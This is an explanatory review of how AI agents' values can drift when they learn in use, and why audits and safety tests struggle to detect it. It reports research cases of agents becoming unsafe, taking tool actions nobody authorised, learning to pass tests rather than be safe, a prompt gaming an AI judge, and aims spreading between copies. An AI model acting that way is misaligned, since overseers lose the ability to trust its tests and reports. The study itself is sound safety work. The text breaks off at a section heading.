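# Detecting value drift in AI agents that learn by changing their behaviour instead of storing records

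## Memory as a record and memory as a change in behaviour

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks over many steps, such as answering mail, writing code or booking travel. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers who want an agent to improve with use, or to suit a particular person, have to add some form of memory. Broadly, they can have the agent write down what it learns in notes that people can read, or they can train the model further. Further training changes the numbers inside the model, and so changes how the agent behaves, without producing a written statement of what it learned. An agent that learns this way is harder to check, because there are no notes that might show whether it has become less careful or less honest.

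Suppose a company builds two versions of the same assistant. When a user asks about recipes, both versions keep adding warnings about raw egg, hot oil and sharp knives, and the user complains each time. The first version adds the line "user dislikes warnings" to a text file, and the software gives that line to the model at the start of every later conversation. In the second version, a training program treats each complaint as a sign of a bad reply and adjusts the model's weights to make replies with warnings less likely, without using a file. After a month, both assistants answer recipe questions without warning about raw egg, and the user may well be unable to tell them apart.

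An auditor can check the note-writing assistant by opening its file, finding the line about warnings and comparing it with the conversations. The line is too broad, since every complaint was about cooking. The auditor can narrow it, or delete it and confirm that the warnings come back. In the retrained assistant, the auditor can see that a few million numbers have changed since last month, and by how much, but can't tell from the numbers which changes affect warnings. To learn what the month's training did, the auditor has to question the assistant and compare its answers with those of an older copy. Questions about recipes will reveal the change that everybody already knows about. More worryingly, the assistant may also have stopped warning people about mixing bleach with ammonia, and the auditor will discover that only by thinking to ask about it.

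The auditor of the note-writing assistant also has to do some testing, because nobody can tell from "user dislikes warnings" whether the model will stop warning the user about bleach. But the auditor can use the note to decide where to start.

### Weights, context and training

A language model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine which text it is likely to produce for a given input. This input, called the context, consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that the software adds. Text in the context affects behaviour only while it stays there, whereas a change to the weights affects how the model handles every context. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these two ways of changing behaviour in-context learning and in-weight learning. A model also builds up internal working states as it reads a context. Nobody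 can read these states directly, but *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on the design of personalised agents, points out that they typically vanish when the session ends.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with good answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reward-based training, the model writes its own answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. The score may come from a person, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences or, in an agent that learns during use, the user's reaction. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective for one common method, which is to maximise the reward minus a constant β times a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a fixed earlier copy. This penalty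 limits the total change but doesn't distinguish harmful change from harmless change, so a model can stay close to its earlier copy on nearly every question and still differ on the few that matter for safety.

Keeping a separately retrained copy of a whole model for each user would cost far too much. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that sits on top of a fixed model, often one adapter per user or per task. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and the paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021), gives the rule. A model consists largely of big grids of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a change ΔW to it, so that the model computes with

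W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, which makes B tall and thin and A short and wide. Training touches only B and A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) offers 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that size the adapter needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, against 16,777,216 in the matrix itself, a saving by a factor of 256.

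An adapter with a rank of 8 changes a matrix through eight pairs of patterns. Each pair responds to one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. Listing these patterns in a form a person could understand is hard, because each is an unlabelled string of 4,096 numbers and a model contains many matrices. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) used private adapters with 4.19 million numbers per user for comparison.

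### Four designs, from most to least readable

The most readable design is an explicit memory store, a collection of notes, facts or past episodes outside the model that people can read, edit and delete item by item. *MAPLE* gives the example of a user called Sarah, whose entry might read "prefers code examples over prose explanations". Sarah can see, correct or remove the entry, and a developer puzzled by a reply can check which entries were in the context at the time. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) likewise links this form of memory to accountability, because people can trace a decision back to particular stored items. Readable notes can still mislead. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, that a stored procedure may leave out the evidence that once justified it. A workflow that succeeded through some shortcut can end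 up stored as a general skill.

A less readable design keeps the notes but adds learned retrieval weighting, a trained rule that decides which stored memories the model sees for a given task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes one such system, Memory-T1, in which reward-based training shapes how the agent selects memories from the relevant time. In this design, the agent's behaviour can change while its notes stay the same. For example, the cooking assistant's store might hold two entries, one about the user's irritation at a warning and one about the user's thanks for a warning that a jar had probably gone off. If training came to favour the first entry, the assistant would stop giving warnings, but an auditor who compared this month's notes with last month's would find no difference. The change would be in the retrieval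 rule, a set of learned numbers, so the notes would be an accurate but incomplete guide to what the agent will do.

The per-user adapter has no readable part. In *MAPLE*'s version of the example, an adapter for users like Sarah leads the model to write with more technical depth, but no sentence describes the preference. Sui and colleagues' method suggests that using fewer parameters would not make the adapter readable. They train a large shared component across many users and then fit just eight numbers to each new user, and the method beat all the alternatives they tried on six personalisation tasks. Those eight numbers do not state what the agent learned about the user, because they have an effect only through the shared component, which also consists of learned numbers.

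An adapter does have one practical advantage, which is that removing it fully restores the original model. But nobody can remove only the lesson about warnings and keep the lesson about metric units in the same way, because both are spread across the same numbers. An adapter also isn't necessarily a memory. Han and colleagues note that an ordinary LoRA adapter stays fixed after training, and they count it as memory only when it persistently carries information about a user or task and has some policy for writing to it and rolling it back.

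Memory is hardest to read in agents whose shared weights keep changing while people use them, such as those trained with OpenClaw-RL. Lasting updates to an agent in service are called continual learning. When all users share the updated weights, one person's complaints about raw egg can change the replies everyone gets. Ding and colleagues propose, as a basic rule for agent memory, that no operation should silently widen the set of people or tasks a stored item applies to, but a shared weight update has no built-in limit of this kind. They also found no weight-memory system in their survey with a working delete, meaning a way to trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse that update without repeating the whole training history.

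The per-user adapter and the shared weights are both examples of implicit adaptation, a lasting change in an agent's behaviour that is caused by experience and held in learned numbers, with no readable statement of what the agent learned. The retrieval rule is another example, although the notes around it can be read. Ding and colleagues write that a written lesson and a weight change may contain the same know-how, but that only the written lesson can be "deleted, attributed, and rolled back."

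Developers have sound reasons to accept this. Notes take up room in the context, and the model has to process them again each time. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), which compares the efficiency of memory designs, says that memory in weights and internal states saves text and time but is harder to inspect and edit. Dorovatas and colleagues add that models do worse as contexts grow longer, and that a model with frozen weights cannot follow deep changes in its users' needs. They recommend combining both kinds of memory. The agent would store new experience outside the model, and an occasional training phase would replay it and incorporate the useful part into the weights.

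According to *MAPLE*, most production systems combine several forms of memory, so an auditor who checks only the stored records can miss some of what an agent has learned. Suppose the assistant writes "user dislikes warnings" in March, a training run uses the month's notes in April, and the user deletes the note in May. The note is gone from the store, but the lesson may well survive in the weights. Ding and colleagues make this point about document collections, where removing a document from the search index does not remove its influence on summaries or on any weights trained from it. A readable store therefore shows that an agent has explicit memory but doesn't rule out other kinds.

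### Disposition, adaptation and drift

Training changes a model's dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as refusing a dangerous request. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next, even if the model hasn't changed. A disposition is therefore measured by how often the model acts in that way. Bhatia and colleagues' definition of a model's values reflects this. They ask the model many questions on one topic, collect several answers to each, and estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the issue. The averages of these probabilities are the model's value on that topic. The questions are probes, meaning tasks given to an agent to bring out a disposition. Subtracting the averages of an earlier saved version from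 those of a later one gives the size of the shift.

Bhatia and colleagues call any such shift in expressed values "value drift", whether or not the developers intended it. An audit needs a narrower definition, because most changes in a learning agent are intended. In this narrower sense, value drift is a change that nobody requested or approved in dispositions that matter morally or for safety.

The cooking assistant adapted when it stopped giving raw-egg warnings, because the user wanted them gone. Suppose the same month of training also made it willing to explain how to make a toxic gas, which it used to refuse to do. That change would be drift, because the user never raised the subject and the developer would have strongly objected.

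Other cases are less clear. Suppose the user also complains twice about being told to see a doctor, and the assistant stops suggesting one, even when the user mentions chest pain. The user did ask for something close to that, but the developer was never consulted and would probably have refused. Whether this is drift depends on whose approval counts and on how far a complaint about one kind of remark extends to similar remarks, and no measurement can settle either question. A test might show that the assistant recommended a doctor nine times in ten in March and twice in ten in April. To call the difference drift, the auditor also needs to know which changes the user and the developer had agreed to accept, preferably from a document written before the test.

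Written memory makes that bookkeeping possible in principle. Ding and colleagues want every stored item to carry an authority (what permits it to influence an action) and a scope (which users, tasks or tools it covers). For the note about warnings, a developer could record the user's own wish as the authority and limit the scope to cooking questions. Developers can't attach either label to a single lesson in the weights, so any limits on what training may change have to be written in a separate document, and somebody has to test whether the agent keeps to them.

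### What an auditor may hold

An agent that keeps no readable account of what it has learned may still leave plenty of other evidence. The most basic is a log of events, including conversations, complaints and training times. The auditor could see from a good log that the user objected to nine cooking warnings and two references to doctors, but not what the agent learned from those objections.

Training data are the examples and scores used in the updates, and they may differ a lot from the log if a program filtered, rewrote or graded the conversations first. They are stronger evidence than the log, but hard to interpret before training. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama model separately on two public datasets. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks for teaching a model to follow instructions, raised the average probability that the model's answers supported immigration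 by 0.15. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability roughly peaked within the first tenth of training. The WildChat result makes sense in hindsight, because the answers in it came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often gave noncommittal replies. More generally, the models moved towards the stances in their training data, so an auditor can find clues there. But to measure those stances, Bhatia and colleagues had to choose the topics first and then search for examples close to them, which is hard for an auditor who doesn't yet know what has changed.

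Saved versions are copies of the agent's weights from particular moments. Bhatia and colleagues kept one every 100 or 500 training steps, depending on the dataset, which let them date the shifts. An auditor would normally pick one saved version as the reference to compare with the current agent. A developer can also restore a saved version, but this discards everything the agent has learned since, including good lessons. Rollback may not be available, however. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, covering agent memory of every type, only 27 offered any mechanism for it.

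Implicit adaptation, by definition, leaves no readable statement of what the agent learned. Some writers on AI safety are referring to this absence when they distinguish inscrutable updates from legible ones. Whether any other record of the learning exists depends on whether somebody decided to keep it.

| Design | Log of events | Training data | Saved versions | Readable statement of what the agent learned |
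|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Conversations and edits to the notes | None, as no training takes place | Earlier copies of the notes | Yes |
| Notes with learned retrieval weighting | The same, plus which notes the rule chose | The scores that trained the rule | Earlier copies of the notes and the rule | For the notes, but not for the rule |
| Per-user adapter | One user's conversations and the training times | That user's history | Earlier adapters, and the model without one | No |
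| Continual updates to shared weights | All users' conversations and the training times | Pooled data from many users | Copies of the whole model | No |

Han and colleagues rate memory in weights as the type with the weakest support for auditing and deletion. For sensitive uses, they recommend pairing it with outside records of where each update came from, logs of edits, and tests of whether an update changed only the behaviour it was meant to change. The records and logs are ordinary engineering, but the tests are much harder because they have to check for changes in anything else the agent might do.

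### The parallel with human memory

Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, draws a similar distinction in people. Memory is explicit when a task requires conscious recollection of earlier experiences, and implicit when those experiences improve performance on a task that doesn't require recollecting them. In one of his examples, reported by the psychologist Édouard Claparède in 1911, a woman with amnesia refused to shake Claparède's hand after he had pricked her with a pin, though she didn't remember the pin. *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions*, a review of research on stress, describes this type of memory as neither true nor false because it does not represent the world. This applies well to agents. An auditor can check the record "User dislikes warnings" against the conversations, but can't check a change in the weights that way because it contains no claim. To study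 implicit memory, psychologists developed indirect tests, which infer learning from performance, alongside direct tests that ask people what they remember.

In other respects the analogy is loose. Schacter's definitions concern a person's conscious experience at the moment of remembering, and he warns that they do not imply two separate memory systems in the brain. For an agent, the distinction depends on whether a readable record exists and needs no claim about consciousness. Claparède's patient also could not report what had happened to her, but the same may not be true of a retrained model. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, use "implicit memory" for everything held in a model's weights, including facts from its original training, which models routinely state. An agent with no record of having learned to drop warnings might, if asked, describe the habit correctly,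 deny it, or invent a reason for it. The auditor can ask, but then has to check the answer against what the agent does when a user asks about bleach.

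## Arguments that learning in use makes safety tests expire

Developers usually test a language model for dangerous behaviour before they release it. If its weights then stay fixed, users get the model that was tested, and the results hold until the developer releases a new version. An agent that keeps learning from its users gradually becomes a different model, so the results describe it less and less accurately. Two pieces from 2026 argue that this could be a problem, but neither measures how quickly it happens in practice.

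### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object to a refusal and explain, often truthfully, that they are security professionals testing their own systems. If training favours whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will learn that people who object usually have a good reason, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less often. The testers' finding may then no longer be true, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

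CodeBot might also learn hacking techniques from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, which would make the original test of its abilities out of date. Or it might become more cautious when questions sound formal and systematic, as testers' questions often do. Repeating the test wouldn't help much then, because it would measure only how CodeBot behaves during tests.

The essay says that a test of such an agent has a "half-life", but doesn't estimate one. It would presumably depend on how much the agent learns and from whom. The argument also has to show that learning changes the behaviour that was tested, since CodeBot could learn a new programming library and still refuse malware requests exactly as before. The essay argues that safety behaviour is likely to change too, because a model's safety training and its other skills share the same weights, and nothing shields one from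 changes to the other. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, adds that safety training now comes late in a model's development, where it can correct what came before, but that an agent that learns in use keeps learning from its users afterwards.

In the worst case, a single update can make a safety test out of date. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no amount of questioning can guarantee that a model will still behave well after one more training step, even on harmless data. Different weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to the same update. Similarly, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 both equal 6, so someone who sees only the product can't tell them apart, but adding 1 to the first number in each pair changes the products to 9 and 12.

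Bakman and colleagues also deliberately built fragile versions of two real language models. On one set of harmful requests, the fragile Llama model gave safe replies about 95% of the time before the update and 9% afterwards, though the update used only 32 ordinary examples. The normal Llama model went from 97.5% to 97.3%. They don't claim that normal training produces such fragility. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that a test result will survive an update, but the results for the normal models give some reason to think that it usually survives a small one.

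### Three routes to changed values

The danger also depends on the kind of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if they can carry an agent arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and inscrutable if people can't read them. Memories may also belong to one copy of an agent or be shared by many. All three properties are matters of degree. According to the post, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and worse still when many copies share them. A per-user adapter is inscrutable but affects only one user, whereas continual training of shared weights may be unbounded, inscrutable and shared by many copies.

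The post then gives three ways an agent's values could change. One is that nobody selects the training data with safety in mind. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but once in use, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

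Reflection could also change an agent's values. The post borrows the term "value systematization" from the researcher Richard Ngo, who uses it for coming to see one's old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian and now care mainly about maximising welfare. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where those aims conflict, and might resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. An ordinary chatbot loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent that learns could keep it and apply it everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether this would change its values much. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers from the same series, eight of nine expected learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected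 early transformative agents, meaning ones able to do most paid work, to drift significantly as a result.

Values could also spread between copies of an agent. Several coding agents working on one project may already share a file of notes, and future agents might share weight updates. The post relies on researcher Alex Mallen's argument that the aims that spread most readily may be among the more dangerous ones, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass that aim on to later copies, while an agent that merely likes tidy code does not. The three routes could also combine if a bad habit learned on the job became a general aim through reflection and then spread to other copies.

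The first of the three arguments needs the fewest assumptions. It requires only that training an agent on a job changes its behaviour outside that job, which experimenters can test directly.

### Why later tests are harder than the first

Automated tools can test a model in thousands of invented situations before release. But to find out how an agent behaves after six months of work, testers would have to supply something similar to six months of experience. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, inventing a memory of the right size may be feasible, but reproducing the history behind it is much harder because in real use one event leads to another. For example, a complaint in March might change how the agent replies in April, and those replies might lead to a different complaint in May.

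Testers could still build artificial histories or test copies of the working agent at regular intervals, but both options are expensive. They could also test the agent without any history and hope that the results carry over. The post is cautiously optimistic about this last option for agents that learn through text and within fairly tight bounds, but not for other agents.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four remedies, and says that none of them is fully developed:

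- drift bounds, which would keep an agent within a measurable distance of its tested version and require new tests if it went further
- logs of what the agent learned in use
- separation of stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from plastic parts, which learn
- continuous certification, in which regulators watch the agent's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

### Limiting how far an agent may drift

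A drift bound needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the size of the change in the weights. Suppose S(θ) is a score for some disposition, such as how often the agent refuses dangerous requests, when its weights are θ. Training then adds a change u. If the score never changes by more than L for each unit of distance, then

|S(θ + u) − S(θ)| ≤ L‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the length of the change. A cap on ‖u‖ therefore does cap the change in behaviour, provided that somebody knows L.

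*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applied this idea to GPT-2, a small, old language model, with an adapter of 147,456 numbers. The experiment estimated L by shifting the adapter in 100 random directions, then multiplied the result by five as a safety margin. All 50 random changes tested within the resulting limit counted as safe, which meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A model could begin explaining how to make a toxic gas without predicting text any worse. Random directions are also an easy test, because training pushes the weights in whatever direction improves the reward fastest.

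Refusals may not change gradually either. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the safe settings of a model's weights as a basin with sharp edges. The model stays safe as its weights move within the basin, but its safety collapses just past the edge, so L would be very large near the edge.

A cleverer limit restricts the direction of each update. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, worked out which direction of change would damage a model's old answers and removed that component from every update. All 8,192 updates met the limit, but in these runs the Mistral model kept only about 4% of the answers it had previously got right. The paper gives a simple geometric example of how this can happen. Damage is proportional to the squared distance from a central point, and the model moves in a straight line at right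 angles to the original outward direction, in ten steps that are each a tenth of the starting distance. By Pythagoras, the squared distance doubles. Every step meets the limit because the limit still uses the original outward direction, even though the harmful direction changes as the model moves.

However, how well the limit worked depended heavily on the details of the experiment. In a follow-up experiment with a fresh measurement at every step, a version of the limit that acted earlier in the training calculation preserved 98% of the old answers, but the same version preserved only 55% on two further sets of questions. The old answers also came from tasks such as following a set format, so the experiments show how skills get lost and apply to values only by analogy.

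An auditor could instead measure how much a model's behaviour has changed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL divergence predicted how much a model forgot far more consistently than the size of the weight change did. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition model and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52.

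Like the penalty in reward-based training, an average KL divergence can miss a rare but serious change. Suppose an agent used to refuse a dangerous request 99% of the time and now refuses it half the time. The KL divergence for that choice is about 0.64. If such a request comes up in one conversation in 10,000, it adds about 0.00006 to the average, which is too little to trigger any reasonably set alarm.

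Stronger guarantees exist for small systems. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of weight settings in which a model provably meets a stated requirement, then moves any update that leaves the region back inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data the model learns from. The paper demonstrates the method on small image-recognition networks and on the final layer of text classifiers, but the calculation becomes less precise as networks get deeper. Someone also has to state the requirement in advance, so a region calculated to preserve refusals of malware requests guarantees nothing about medical advice.

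A regulator might worry that a company would misreport how far its agent has drifted. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) offers a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared limit, which outsiders can check without seeing the weights. The paper makes clear that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On this evidence, an auditor can use such a limit to decide when to test again, but not to replace the test.

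The proposal to separate stable from plastic parts has a similar problem. Ma and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only adapters, but the old answers still disappeared. Freezing the part that holds the safety training doesn't protect behaviour if a part that is still learning can change the output.

### Testing without teaching

Continuous certification would require frequent tests, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an agent which learns from every interaction will also learn from the tests. It might learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. An auditor with access to a copy of the agent can avoid this fairly simply by switching off learning in the copy, testing it and then deleting it. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) did something close to this, freezing an agent's stored knowledge after 30 database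 tasks and testing it on the next ten. It also compared the full store with a version missing one entry, to find out whether that entry did harm. That comparison isn't possible with implicit adaptation, because there are no separate entries to remove.

An auditor who can only talk to the live agent can't test a frozen copy. Even tests on frozen copies can influence the agent if its developers release only the updates that pass. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favourite vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

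Checks on individual updates can also be unreliable. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that checks before accepting an agent's updates agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules led to fewer visible setbacks but didn't make the checks more accurate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends checking twice, once when an agent changes and again when it uses the change. That seems wise if the first check is little better than a coin toss, though it requires more testing.

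### What a log leaves out

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants companies to keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use. But as with the cooking assistant, a log would record CodeBot's conversations and not what it learned from them. Each exchange in which a user objected, explained and got help might look reasonable.

Bakman and colleagues' fragile models are a more extreme case, because the examples that triggered the bad behaviour were unrelated to it. The LessWrong post also mentions subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that show no visible sign of it. An auditor could read every line of a log of such data and still miss the change.

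Logs are more useful when combined with tests. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same ability before the agent learns something, immediately afterwards, and again after a later update. It also recommends running a matching agent whose memory gets reset, so that testers can separate the effects of learning from everything else. A log records the feedback, conflicts and changes of tools or rules between tests. If refusals dropped between two tests, the auditor would know which weeks of the log to read. Such records could also help investigators work out whether the original training or later learning caused an accident.

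### Reasons to let agents learn anyway

Text memories have risks of their own. An agent whose learning is all stored in files can copy them to start another agent with the same habits, without stealing any weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges this risk but treats opaque memories shared by many copies as a greater concern. Readable lessons can also have surprising effects. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction may change behaviour a lot and a long one hardly at all. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents which reused stored experience became less safe early on and didn't recover.

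Opaque updates may work better for some jobs. The researcher Steven Byrnes, quoted in the LessWrong post, doubts that language models can invent whole new fields of knowledge, but thinks they would need to change their weights to do so. Other writers quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning* expect notes and long contexts to be good enough for most work. If they are right, companies will have little reason to accept the risks of opaque updates.

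According to the post, companies might keep their most freely learning agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots to the public. Each snapshot would be a fixed model, so the expiry argument would apply mainly inside the company. The Oxford essay said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models, though Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already trains on live use.

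Character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and values, might also keep an agent from drifting. The LessWrong post suggests doing a little of it every day before the agent goes back into service. Ma and colleagues provide some indirect support, because mixing old examples into new training raised the share of old answers that Mistral kept from 5% to 98%. But repetition may not protect values as well as it protects answers, and each daily session would be another update to test. Learning in use would also let developers correct a newly discovered fault quickly.

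Finally, an agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest. Today's models often lose their earlier reasoning before anyone asks about it. But this benefit depends on remembering particular events, and an agent that retains only changes to its weights may have no such memories.

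## Experiments on agents whose memories can be read

If an agent keeps its memories as text, an auditor can read every one of them. Reading them may not be enough to detect drift, because several experiments from 2026 suggest that harmful changes in behaviour often don't come from notes that look harmful. In all of these experiments the model's weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from the stored material or from how the software chose among it.

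### Private habits and professional decisions

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that know about a user's private life and then do the user's professional work. In one example, the agent's memory includes that the user skims novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, it sets the checking mode to "quick", which the user never asked for, although "comprehensive" would be appropriate.

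Agents do this kind of work through tool calls, which are requests to other software. The agent fills in the settings for each request, and people rarely look at them. To test how far memories affect these settings, the researchers built MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 scenarios. It has three scenarios for each combination of five kinds of bias (impatience, frugality, minimalism, comfort with risk, and a dislike of asking for help) and seven professional domains (healthcare, finance, law, software infrastructure, education, e-commerce and marketing). Each model runs every scenario five times without memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with biased ones.

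For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that matter for safety, performance or legal compliance, and which values would count as worse. The degradation rate is the share of those settings that take a worse value with memories than without. Subtracting the rate for neutral memories from the rate for biased ones separates the effect of the bias from the effect of having any memories.

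Across eight models, the degradation rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Another version of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, covers seven models and uses an AI judge to score, from 1 to 5, how far the tool calls departed from the unbiased ones. Biased memories raised this "deflection" score by up to 3.6 points. The two measures can't be converted into each other, but both indicate a large effect.

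The effect is also a worst case, because an AI system revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. They don't estimate how often ordinary users' memories cause such errors. Still, most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2 did, so the effect wasn't just due to one model's quirks.

Some of the biased memories shared words with the tool settings, such as "economy" for both a class of travel and a level of service. Swapping memories between scenarios to remove the shared words left 85% of the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4, so for some models much of the problem is simple word association.

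Real tools have settings of this kind too. An automated scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 608 as susceptible. Attempts to induce drift succeeded in 42 of the 50 flagged tools tested, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, a project containing regulated health software changed from private to public.

An auditor who read the memories in MEMDRIFT would find plausible statements about someone's taste in books, clothes and holidays, with nothing to correct. The error lies in how the model applies them, and the auditor would find it only by looking at the tool calls. Notes written by real memory software might make the error easier to spot. The researchers also tested three popular memory frameworks, which select what to keep from a conversation. These often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction, and the drift persisted. An auditor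 could at least see that such a note is too broad, as "user dislikes warnings" was.

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories cut GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 with neutral memories. A filter that used a small model to discard irrelevant memories before the main model saw them removed every biased memory in MEMDRIFT. But this is easy in MEMDRIFT, where private life and work are strictly separate. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a memory that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer is relevant to planning meals because it implies vegetarianism. A filter that misses such connections makes the agent less useful, so developers may be tempted to loosen it.

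### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Agents also store records of their own past work so that they can repeat what succeeded. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how such records affect safety. Their method comes from a September 2025 study of "misevolution", its term for the gradual drift of agents that modify themselves. The agent design they tested retrieves successful past episodes that resemble the current task. In each of 40 cases, they gave the agent a list of past actions with the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. Another AI model judged whether the response was safe.

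Like CodeBot, such an agent may come to favour whatever satisfies users. For example, a customer-service agent whose refunds earned good ratings may start offering refunds that nobody authorised. The averages below, calculated from the report's results for 11 models, show how much the records mattered.

| Domain | Unsafe responses without stored episodes | With stored episodes | With stored episodes and a safety prompt |
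|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medical | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Financial | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception to these averages, giving no unsafe responses in any domain, with or without the records. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in service but stayed at 0% in finance. Stored successes therefore don't make every model unsafe, and an auditor can't predict the effect from the records alone. The safety prompt also had inconsistent effects. It reduced GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100% to 0% but left its rate in service at 100%, and two other models became worse in sales. With 40 cases over four domains, individual results are imprecise, but a rise from almost zero to 89% is far too large to be noise.

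The past episodes in that experiment came with feedback that rewarded shortcuts. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* describes a milder case, in which agents collected experience only from harmless tasks and still became less safe. On a set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%. The longer prompt didn't cause this rise, since the rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length.

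The researchers then looked at cases where the stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved memories of how to do a task, including general routines such as opening a container and placing an object in it. Records of completed tasks contain many examples of acting and few of refusing, which seems to make the agent more willing to act on a dangerous request. Showing the agent more of these harmless records at once made it even less safe. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

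Memories can also become misleading as they accumulate. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over three rounds of related questions, using a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries were mostly accurate but left out a warning or an exception. After each round, the software added the agent's answer to the memory, and in some runs a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. With this feedback, Qwen3-235B's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 75% in the first round to 90% in the third on tasks that used tools, and from 77% to 83% on question-answering tasks.

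Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for correcting their memories. On the question-answering tasks, this cut the same model's third-round rate to 27%, compared with 54% for a safety prompt. On the tool-use tasks, the rate was still 82%. Editing helps only if somebody recognises which entries need it, and that was apparently harder when the flaw was in a routine that had worked before.

### Reading notes beside the questions that call them up

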